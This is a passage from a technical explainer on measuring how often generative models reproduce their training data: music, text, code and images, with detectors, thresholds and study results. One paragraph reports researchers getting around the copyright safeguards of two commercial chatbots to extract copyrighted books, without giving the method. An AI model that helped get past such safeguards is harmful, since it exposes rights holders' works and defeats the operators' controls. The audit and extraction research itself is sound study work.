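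None of the 32 copies reproduced a composition in a different timbre, which is what Suno did with "Atemlos". The test also left out vocals, bass and drums. It therefore doesn't show how well musicDNA or CLEWS would find a copied tune with a new singer. Version matching systems learn from pairs of that kind, so their advantage over CLAP should be even larger for such copies, but nobody has measured this on confirmed copies from a generator.

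The researchers also regenerated the one clearly copied stem eight times with its original inputs and different random seeds, and musicDNA matched all eight outputs to the same training recording. When they removed the context, it matched none of the eight outputs. The model might still produce the copy without the context, since a copy that appeared 30% of the time would have about a 6% chance of being absent from all eight attempts. But an auditor who didn't use the original inputs could easily have missed a recording that the model reproduced in all eight attempts with them.

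### Copies of written notes

Some generators produce written notes, usually as MIDI files, instead of audio. Copies are easier to define in this form because the singer, instrument and recording quality don't matter. Early tests looked for the longest passage that also appears in the training set, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020). Such a test can miss much of a copy if a single note is changed. If a model reproduces a 16-note tune but alters the ninth note, the longest identical passage has only eight notes.

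Later measures allow for small changes. *MIDI-GPT* (2025) places the notes on a grid of pitch against time and counts the cells that differ. The 2022 version of the originality report, a measure by Yin and colleagues, uses geometric hashing. This recognises a pattern from the relative positions of its points, much as Wang's method does with peaks. Using the report, they found that Music Transformer, an early note generator, increasingly repeated its training pieces when it was trained for too long.

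Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSIMuse*, also used a grid, with 16 time steps per bar. Their method ignores octaves, so a high C and a low C count as the same note. It slides one grid over the other, trying different starting points, all 12 keys, and 17 ratios of note length from one sixteenth to 16 times the original. For each position, it calculates

overlap = cells where both pieces have a note / cells where at least one does

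Suppose two one-bar passages each fill 16 cells, and 12 of those cells coincide. Together they fill 20 different cells, so the overlap is 12/20, or 0.6. The method reduces the score when it must shift or stretch a piece a long way to find the match.

Ji and colleagues planted copied passages of one to eight bars in 16-bar pieces, and even a single copied bar raised the average score. They then tested the system on real plagiarism disputes, where it had to rank the original first for each disputed melody. The table gives the number of originals each method found. BMM-Det is an earlier method that matches melodies note by note.

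| Method | 29 disputes, 29 candidates | 18 court cases, 39 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| SSIMuse | 23 | 9 |
| BMM-Det | 24 | 8 |
| MERT | 16 | 9 |
| CLAP | 12 | 5 |

CLAP and MERT take audio rather than notes as input, so Ji and colleagues rendered every melody with the same piano sound. Differences in timbre therefore can't explain CLAP's low score, which suggests that it is poor at telling melodies apart. Even the best methods found only half of the originals in the court cases among just 39 candidates, whereas a training set would contain many thousands.

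To use these methods on a recording such as Suno's "Atemlos", an auditor would first need to transcribe it, and would miss some copies because of transcription errors.

Research on written notes has paid more attention than audio research to how much overlap is normal. Human composers reuse common phrases, so even a new song will partly match older ones. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) compares two-bar melodies from a generator with the most similar ones in its training set, and does the same for human-written songs that the generator never saw. The two sets of scores were similar. The researchers also built simple programs that deliberately copy training music, to see what scores copying would produce. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) also uses unseen songs for comparison. If 4% of new human songs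 exceed a similarity threshold, the same rate among generated songs is no evidence of memorisation.

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) compares each generated melody with its two closest training melodies. If only one is very close, the model has probably copied it. If both are about equally close, all three may just share a common pattern. This test would fail on a training set that contains duplicate songs, like MixAudio's, because a copy of a duplicated song would have two equally close matches and the test would treat it as a common pattern.

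### What "no memorisation found" means

Finding no match rules out different kinds of copying depending on the detector, and the result applies only to the prompts and training data that the auditor tested.

| Detector | What a clean result supports | Copies it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording fingerprint | No output closely matched the sound of a stored recording | Passages whose sound the decoder changed, and new performances |
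| Token positions | The model did not continue the tested clips with nearly the same tokens | Copies that start slightly late, and copies of other songs |
| Token counts | The continuations used a different mix of tokens from the originals | Copies that use different tokens, and copies of other songs |
| CLAP, then listening | The outputs that sounded most like training clips were not copies | Copies that CLAP ranked too low for anyone to hear |
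| Version matching, then listening | The outputs closest in melody and harmony were not copies | Short phrases, and copies below the threshold |
| Written notes | No output had nearly the same notes as a training piece | Copied sounds, and notes lost in transcription |

The developers of Stable Audio checked for memorisation by using CLAP to select outputs and then listening to them. For *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), they found 5,566 repeated recordings in their training set and prompted the model with the descriptions of those recordings, along with 586 descriptions from elsewhere. They listened to the 50 outputs that CLAP placed closest to the training data and found no memorisation. For *Stable Audio Open* (2024), a later model, they did the same with 11,000 random training prompts and again found none. Listening let them rule out false matches, but they would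 have missed any memorised output that CLAP did not select.

Messina, Ronchini and colleagues got a different result from the same Stable Audio Open model in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025). They picked 60 training items that seemed likely to trigger memorisation and prompted the model with their descriptions. In one example, the output followed the training recording almost moment by moment, as measured by CLAP. The developers had tested 11,000 random prompts, but a smaller, targeted search can be better at finding rare copies.

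Messina and colleagues then steered the model away from the closest training clip while it was generating. Average CLAP similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.40, but average MERT similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The CLAP result is weak evidence that copying had stopped, because the steering worked by lowering CLAP similarity. The MERT result is hard to interpret because almost any two pieces of music get a high raw MERT score. Listening to the outputs would have been a better test.

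*YuE* (2025), which introduces an open model that generates whole songs, uses a version matching system instead. The developers prompted the model with lyrics and 30 seconds of audio from training songs, and compared 1,200 outputs with 1,200 training songs. The similarity scores were well below those for known covers. This method could detect a copied tune with a new singer, which the other developers' tests would probably miss. But it compares whole songs, so a single copied chorus might hardly raise the score. The developers also scored every output against every training song and looked at the top 1% of scores, but a few genuine copies would be hard to see among those roughly 14,400 pairs.

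A detector's recall determines how much a clean result says about the rate of copying. If an auditor checks n random outputs and finds no copies, the highest rate of copying that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

highest plausible rate = 3 / (n × recall)

This is 0.3% for 1,000 outputs and a perfect detector. It rises to 0.43% with CLEWS's recall of 0.69 and to about 10% with CLAP's recall of 0.03. CLAP may well do better on Stable Audio Open's full tracks than on MixAudio's stems. But if its recall were still 0.03, finding nothing in 11,000 outputs would be compatible with a copying rate of 0.9%, or about 100 undetected copies.

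## Matching generated text and code against training data

Text is easier to match than music because it consists of separate symbols. A copied sentence has the same words in the same order, so a computer can search for exact copies without an embedding or a similarity score. This also works for song lyrics, the subject of GEMA's separate case against OpenAI. But exact search misses paraphrases, and someone still has to decide how many matching words make a copy.

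### Looking up exact copies

Reading through trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so exact search needs an index. A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. For the text "to be or not to be", the list is:

| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
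| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. "To be" occurs at positions 5 and 1, which are the last two rows. The computer finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search, which takes only about 40 halvings for a trillion entries.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for several large text collections. Their index uses two bytes to store each token (a word or part of a word) and five for its entry in the suffix array. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took about two days to build and occupies 10 terabytes of disk space. It counts the occurrences of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average, and can retrieve the documents that contain it. A plain table of every five-token phrase in the same collection would take 28 terabytes and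 wouldn't cover longer phrases. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index for searching even larger collections.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The reference collection is the full training set of 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. For each starting point in an answer, the system finds where the rest of the answer would go in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that position must contain the longest match. In the example above, "not to worry" would go just after "not to be", so the longest match is "not to".

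Most of the matches are ordinary phrases, so the system keeps only the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the training data score one in a million. Two tokens that each make up 0.001% score one in ten billion, so the system ranks that match as rarer even though it is shorter. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and highlights the matching words in the answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of 450 tokens.

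An exact match can still come from an irrelevant document. In a test of OLMoTrace on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant only 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document did not necessarily cause the answer. OLMoTrace's matches also never extend past the end of a sentence, so a copied page would show up as many short matches.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

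One changed word splits an exact match in two, and scattered edits can leave no long match. MinHash tolerates such edits because it compares texts by the short phrases they share. Developers mostly use it to remove duplicates before training, but it can also compare outputs with training data.

The method cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words or characters. With three-word shingles, "the old man sat by the river" has five: "the old man", "old man sat", "man sat by", "sat by the" and "by the river". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

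J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing "river" to "fire" alters one shingle, so the two sentences share 4 of 6 distinct shingles and have a similarity of 0.67. Changing "sat" to "stood" alters three shingles, and the similarity falls to 2/8, or 0.25. Changing one word has less effect on the similarity of longer texts because it alters a much smaller fraction of their shingles.

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every shingle in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If both texts contain that shingle, their smallest numbers match, and otherwise they differ. The probability of a match therefore equals the texts' Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions produces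 the signatures, and the fraction of matching numbers estimates the similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 when the true similarity is 0.5.

With billions of documents, there are also too many pairs of signatures to compare. The system therefore divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks up each band in an index. Two texts become candidates if at least one entire band is identical, much as Haitsma and Kalker's search needs only one short code without errors. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) gives the derivation. If two texts have similarity s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

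1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table compares 20 bands of 5 with 8 bands of 8, the setting that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses for a collection of old Polish texts.

| Jaccard similarity | Caught with r = 5, b = 20 | Caught with r = 8, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 77% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The system can then calculate the exact similarity of each candidate pair and discard those below its threshold. This removes false matches but can't recover pairs that never became candidates.

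MinHash works poorly when an output copies only part of a document. Suppose a 300-word answer copies 100 consecutive words from a 1,000-word article. With five-word shingles, they share 96 of their 1,196 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.08. At r = 5 and b = 20, MinHash has less than a one in 10,000 chance of catching the pair. Containment, the share of the answer's shingles that also occur in the article, is a better measure. In this example it is 96/296, or 32%. In the Polish collection, after the researchers had used MinHash to remove near-duplicates, about 6% of a sample of 2,944 documents were still at least half contained in the training set.

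MinHash also missed different editions of the same Polish book when one was a clean transcription and the other a scan with old spelling and recognition errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) notes that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity too. These are the textual equivalent of cover versions, and finding them requires comparing meaning.

### Checks on generated code

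GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, checks the output of its coding assistant, Copilot, for exact matches with public code. In June 2022 it let users block any suggestion with at least 150 matching characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. GitHub conceded in *Preview* (2022) that blocking did not suit every use and promised a way to see the matching code instead. It began testing this feature, called code referencing, the following year (GitHub, 2023). The feature lists the repositories (published projects) that contain the code and their licences.

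Copilot compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. It discards matching suggestions or shows them with a reference, depending on the user's settings. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. That figure includes common code that anyone might write and leaves out altered copies, so it isn't a memorisation rate.

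The index also differs from the model's training data. GitHub refreshes it every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. If a programmer deletes a project, the next refresh may remove it from the index, but a model trained on the project could still reproduce it.

Renaming the variables in a program breaks many exact matches without changing what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested a more tolerant search, starting from Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarised code. Winnowing removes comments and spaces, hashes every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash in every group of four consecutive ones as a fingerprint. Two programs that share at least eight consecutive characters therefore share a fingerprint, and renaming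 a variable affects only the fingerprints near where it appears.

Winnowing becomes slow on very large collections, so Gurioli and colleagues added a neural network that computes an embedding for each piece of code. They trained it to give a fragment an embedding close to that of the full program it came from, even after random renaming. Their system retrieves the 100 closest programs and ranks them with Winnowing. On a collection of 100,000 programs, it ranked the right source about as well as Winnowing alone for renamed fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for those of 60 tokens or more. They left more heavily rewritten code out of the test because it may draw on many programs and have no single source.

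### Blocking copies during generation

A system can also check each token before adding it to the output, but the lookup has to be very fast. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a Bloom filter for this, a data structure that records which sequences occur in a collection without storing them.

A Bloom filter begins as a long row of zeros. Several hash functions turn each sequence in the collection into positions in the row, and the system sets those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, the system computes its positions the same way. If any of them is still 0, the sequence is definitely not in the collection. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those positions. The filter can therefore block an original phrase by mistake, but it never misses an exact copy of a sequence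 in the collection. Unlike a suffix array, it can't show which document a match came from.

MemFree, a method by Ippolito and colleagues, checks whether the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model chooses a different token. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, a filter storing every ten-token sequence would take up 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only repeated sequences, which models are more likely to memorise, reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes.

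MemFree prevents exact copies of the stored sequences, but Ippolito and colleagues found that models still produced close paraphrases, some nearly identical to the original. In unfiltered output, counting close copies as well as exact ones raised the number of memorised passages by up to a factor of two. They caution that their similarity measure may count some passages that a reader would not consider copied, and miss others that a reader would.

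*SCOPE* (2025) also notes that paraphrases and minor edits can pass such a filter. In *CopyBench* (2024), MemFree reduced literal copying to zero but hardly changed how often models reused a story's events and characters.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that rewrites copied passages after the model has finished its answer. BloomScrub checks every run of 25 characters with a Bloom filter and joins overlapping hits into longer quotations. A language model then rewords any quotation over a set length. If long quotations remain after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

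Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on two sets of news articles and measured the longest run of characters that any answer shared with the original text. In the first set, this was 542 characters without protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. In the second, it was 314, 164 and 50. These figures measure only wording, and a reworded passage may still follow the original closely.

Blocking shorter sequences catches more copying but also blocks ordinary phrases and long names. BloomScrub can leave a name in place when there is no other way to write it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which uses MemFree as a baseline for a newer method, tests sequence lengths from three to ten tokens.

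### How much of a book models reproduce

Earlier studies estimated that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Memorisation varies widely between works, which these averages don't show. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation separately for each of 200 books, on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train several of the models.

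For each passage, they calculated the probability that a model would continue 50 tokens of the book with exactly the next 50. This is the product of each token's probability, so it is usually tiny. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They repeated the calculation about every ten characters through each book. The table gives the percentage of the text that lies in at least one passage whose probability reaches the level shown.

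| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
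| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, counting a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text met this standard. Yet the model had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, and could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. The researchers chose half of the 200 books by hand, including many popular ones, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

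Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in 2025 and had to get around the safeguards in two. They joined matching passages separated by only a few words, then counted only those with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book. By this measure, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. Most of the experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

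GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, although its output repeated characters and events from the novel. A comparison based on meaning might have counted some of that output as copying.

### How long a match must be

The 100-word minimum is strict. A lower one would have found more copying, but also more coincidental matches. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured such coincidences using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 and 5,000 from pages written after its training. They gave the model the start of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the right tokens.

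| Length of match | Passages from the training data | Unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model can't have memorised pages it never saw, so we would expect predictable language alone to produce about a quarter of the ten-token rate. At 50 tokens, the rate for unseen pages comes from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

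Unseen passages can also provide the threshold. Suppose the model gives the true continuation of a training passage a certain probability, and only 2 of 999 comparable unseen passages score as high. The estimated chance of such a high score without memorisation is then (1 + 2) / (1 + 999), or 0.3%. If an auditor accepts only passages with a figure of 0.1% or less, no more than about one unseen passage in 1,000 will pass by mistake. At that level, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation in 2.6% of 50-token passages but only 1.1% of ten-token ones. Long unseen continuations have such low probabilities that even a modest probability for a training passage stands out.

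In one study, researchers set the threshold for whole books using a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would be likely to output exactly within 100,000 attempts. Even a perfect search of its outputs would therefore miss most of what it had memorised.

Match length is also central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that fine-tuned commercial models (those trained further on a smaller set of examples) could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure adds up matches as short as five words from many separate outputs. The usual minimum for a single match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 results, reported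 coverage was 20–51%, yet no single output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was meant to reproduce. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which may have supplied some of the matching words.

The longest passages ran to about 460 words, too long to match by chance, so the models had clearly memorised some of the text. But the coverage figure doesn't show how much, because the researchers didn't run the same test on books published after the models were trained. Cooper helped write all three of the other book studies, so this judgement isn't independent, but the Wikipedia results support the objection to very short matches.

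*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also shows that an auditor who searches only web text can miss most of the longest copied passages. The researchers searched for the copied passages in two collections of web text with more than 8 trillion tokens in total. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match there, although pirated book collections contain 80 of the 81 books tested.

### Common phrases, quotations and licences

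A long match can be evidence of memorisation without showing where the model learned the text. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text from four small parts of the book, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other sources. The Llama models reproduced only popular quotations and the copyright notice from books published after their training.

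Quotations can also distort a comparison with unseen text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the unseen book compared with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Llama gives those lines a high probability, which would have raised the threshold and hidden real memorisation in *The Hunger Games*, so the researchers removed such quotations from the unseen book.

In code, the most common matches may be routine exercises. To check that code referencing works, GitHub suggests asking Copilot for FizzBuzz, a short beginner's program. The example log lists a matching file under the GPL, a licence with conditions on reuse. So many people have written nearly the same program that Copilot's suggestion may not have come from this file. Licence text causes similar matches, since the standard GPL notice is longer than 150 characters and appears in a great many projects.

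Gurioli and colleagues ignore any fingerprint that occurs in more than 0.5% of programs, to exclude common code. Ippolito and colleagues, by contrast, store only repeated sequences. Both choices make sense, because a common passage is weak evidence of an output's source but is more likely to be memorised. An operator who wants to measure memorisation should therefore keep matches to common passages and report them separately from matches to a single work.

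## Matching generated images against training data

Images are more like music than text, because saving a photograph in another format changes most of its bytes and there are no words to look up. A search for copies therefore needs fingerprints. Image fingerprints work well on edited copies of a file, but image generators only sometimes produce near-exact copies. More often, they reuse an object or a layout. Estimates of how often they copy range from less than 0.03% to 20% of outputs, largely because researchers count different things.

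### Comparing neighbouring pixels

A perceptual hash is a simple kind of image fingerprint. The travel site Jetsetter used one called the difference hash, or dHash, to keep near-identical photos out of its search page, according to *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*. The version in the software library DataEval shrinks an image to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then compares each pixel with the next one in its row. This gives eight bits per row, or 64 in all.

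The table shows a worked example for a grid of four by three pixels. Higher numbers mean brighter pixels, and a bit is 1 if the left pixel of a pair is brighter than the right one.

| Original pixels | Bits | Pixels after a crop | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 90, 140, 60 | 101 | 90, 123, 113, 60 | 011 |
| 50, 120, 80, 130 | 010 | 120, 93, 97, 130 | 100 |
| 40, 30, 80, 90 | 100 | 30, 63, 83, 90 | 000 |

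Brightening every pixel by 20 changes none of the bits. Compression might turn the last two pixels from 80 and 90 into 86 and 85, which flips one bit. As with Haitsma and Kalker's audio fingerprint, two images match if few enough bits differ, and unrelated images differ in about half their bits.

The right side of the table shows the same image with its left column cut off and the rest stretched to fill the grid. Five of the nine bits change, about as many as would differ between unrelated images. Redrawing an image can change the bits just as much. If a generator moves a face to one side or lights it from another direction, the bright and dark areas fall in different squares, although a viewer still recognises the picture.

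Longer hashes have the same weakness. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched about 99,000 product photographs for the originals of edited copies. Every method worked well on compressed and resized copies. But when copies were cropped to the middle 70% of their width and height, Meta's 256-bit hash PDQ never ranked the original first, whereas a neural network called SSCD did so 98% of the time. Across all the edits, with thresholds that allowed one false match in ten million comparisons, SSCD detected 71.2% of the copies, PDQ 49.5% and dHash none.

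### Training on edited copies

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained SSCD much as Chang and colleagues trained their audio fingerprint. They made two edited copies of each image using crops, flips, blur, colour changes, and added text or emoji. Some edits pasted part of one image into another to imitate partial copies. Each embedding, which image researchers call a descriptor, has 512 numbers.

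A network trained to recognise objects places all photographs of dogs close together, but a copy detector has to keep photographs of two different dogs apart. Pizzi and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, the negative logarithm of the distance from each image to the nearest image that is not a copy of it. Doubling a distance of 0.1 lowers this term as much as doubling a distance of 0.5, so the term has the strongest effect on images that are closest together. This addition raised accuracy more than any other change to the method.

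The main test of SSCD used a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which only 10,000 were copies. The score, micro average precision, ranks the matches for all queries in one list, so unlike the mean average precision used for music, it falls if a false match for one query outranks a true match for another. SSCD scored 56.8 out of 100, compared with 13.1 for the general-purpose network it was based on.

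### Correcting the scores of plain images

A photograph of a clear sky scores high against most other photographs of clear skies, much as a steady hiss resembles many recordings. Pizzi and colleagues correct for this with score normalisation, which subtracts a multiple of the query's average similarity to the closest images in an unrelated background set. Bralios and colleagues later borrowed the method for their audio experiment.

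The correction needs no special search. The system adds one number to each embedding, which is the negative of the correction for the query and 1 for every reference image, so the dot product of the two embeddings is the corrected score. The correction raised SSCD's result from 56.8 to 72.2, and *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) still uses it, with the ten closest background images.

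Pizzi and colleagues warn that the correction can hide content that resembles the background set. That could matter for generators, because the images they memorise are often widespread on the web. If the background set came from the same websites and contained several copies of a memorised poster, the correction would cancel a true match.

Thresholds also depend on the collection. Earlier work on varied photographs had treated an SSCD similarity above 0.6 as a sign of memorisation. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised this to 0.85 because all embryos look much alike. *MONET* (2026) used SSCD to remove 5.22 million duplicates that a perceptual hash had missed in its image collection, but SSCD also matched different images built on the same template.

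### Two searches for copies in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, the subject of Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, makes images from written prompts. It was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders could search its training data, and two groups did so within about a month of each other.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, used 9,000 random captions from a 12-million-image subset of LAION as prompts. They counted an output as a copy if it contained an object or background that also appeared in a training image, with at most minor changes. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image, and many of these were clear copies, though none matched the image that had supplied its caption. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa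 from LAION about 20% of the time, whatever the art on the wall.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a paper often cited under the name of Nicholas Carlini, looked for copies of whole images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total. Different random starting points should give different pictures. They therefore suspected memorisation when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, and compared those with the training images pixel by pixel:

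distance = √(average of (a − b)²)

Here a and b are the values of the same pixel in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. An output counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was 0.15 or less. A new but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count, because it was more than 0.3 from every training image. By this rule, 94 images were copies, or 109 including near-copies identified by eye.

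### Why the rates differ

Even if all 500 outputs from each of those 94 captions were copies, they would make up only 0.027% of the total, 70 times less than Somepalli and colleagues' 1.88%. The gap is probably mainly due to how the studies define copying. Somepalli and colleagues count the sofa under a new painting as copied content, while the other study usually doesn't. The choice of prompts can't explain the gap, because the study with the lower rate used captions of heavily duplicated images, which should produce more copies.

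A later experiment in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) supports this. It generated images from 1,826 prompts already known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion. Only 39 outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and most of the rest reproduced the layout. Requiring ten near-identical outputs also misses some copies. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports copied images that appeared fewer than ten times, and sometimes only once.

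Neither rate describes ordinary use. Prompts taken from the training captions make copying more likely, so *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used 100,000 prompts from real users. Some of the high SSCD scores in that study came only from simple textures. But Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed any copies of the rest.

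Memorisation also depends on the model. Nasr and colleagues found that Imagen, a larger model from Google, had memorised 23 of the 1,000 images they tried, though these were the most duplicated ones.

### How much duplication explains

Somepalli and colleagues counted how often images appeared in the part of LAION they searched. On average, a random image appeared 11.6 times, the closest match to a typical output appeared 3.1 times, and the matches for outputs with a similarity above 0.5 appeared 34.1 times. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, but this is weak evidence because they had deliberately chosen duplicated images.

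A model can copy an image that appears only once in its training data. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images of this kind, although Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Somepalli and colleagues also trained a model on 300 photographs of faces, and it often copied them.

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of removing duplicates on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained a new model, the number of copied images in about a million outputs fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect on web-scale collections.

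They needed their own form of score normalisation to count these copies. With a fixed distance threshold, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its closest training image but about as close to many others. A true copy was 0.07 from its source and more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. They therefore divided each distance by half the generated image's average distance to its 50 nearest training images.

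Removing duplicates may also leave templates behind. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes outputs that reproduce a training image largely intact, with some parts changed. Newer models still produced these outputs after their developers had removed duplicates. This is probably because a shop may photograph the same sofa under hundreds of different prints, and the photographs differ enough as a whole that all of them can stay in the training set.

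### Detectors trained on generated copies

SSCD was trained on edits such as crops and blur, which differ from the changes a generator makes to an image. In *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on generated images instead. They found user prompts that resembled the titles of LAION images, generated a picture from each prompt, and paired it with the matching LAION image. Ten trained annotators graded 40,000 such pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication).

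The detector, PDF-Embedding, computes six vectors for each image, one for each grade. It compares the corresponding vectors of two images and predicts the grade with the highest similarity. For a pair graded 3, for example, training also gives some weight to grades 2 and 4, because predicting a nearby grade is better than predicting a distant one.

On 4,000 pairs held back from training, the correlation between predicted and human grades was 0.56 for PDF-Embedding, 0.47 for the general-purpose model GPT-4V and 0.29 for SSCD. For Stable Diffusion pairs with the top grade, SSCD's average similarity was 0.12, below the 0.5 threshold that Somepalli and colleagues used. PDF-Embedding averaged 0.83 on the same pairs.

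SSCD's low scores don't necessarily mean that it missed memorised images. The annotators gave about a quarter of the pairs a grade of 4 or 5, whereas Somepalli and colleagues found no output that matched the source of its own caption. Some pairs may therefore have received high grades because both pictures fit the same description. *The Null Is the Hard Part* measured this effect on training images that Stable Diffusion had not memorised. For 38% of them, an output made from the image's caption was closer to that image than to at least 95% of random images, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

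Wang and colleagues then searched the same 12 million LAION images for matches to the outputs of six generators. They counted a match as a copy if the detector predicted a grade of 4 or 5, and the share of outputs with a copy ranged from 10.9% for SDXL to 20.2% for Midjourney. Each output went through 12 million comparisons, so a false-match rate of one in 100 million could give up to 12% of outputs a false match. A test on 4,000 pairs cannot measure a rate that low.

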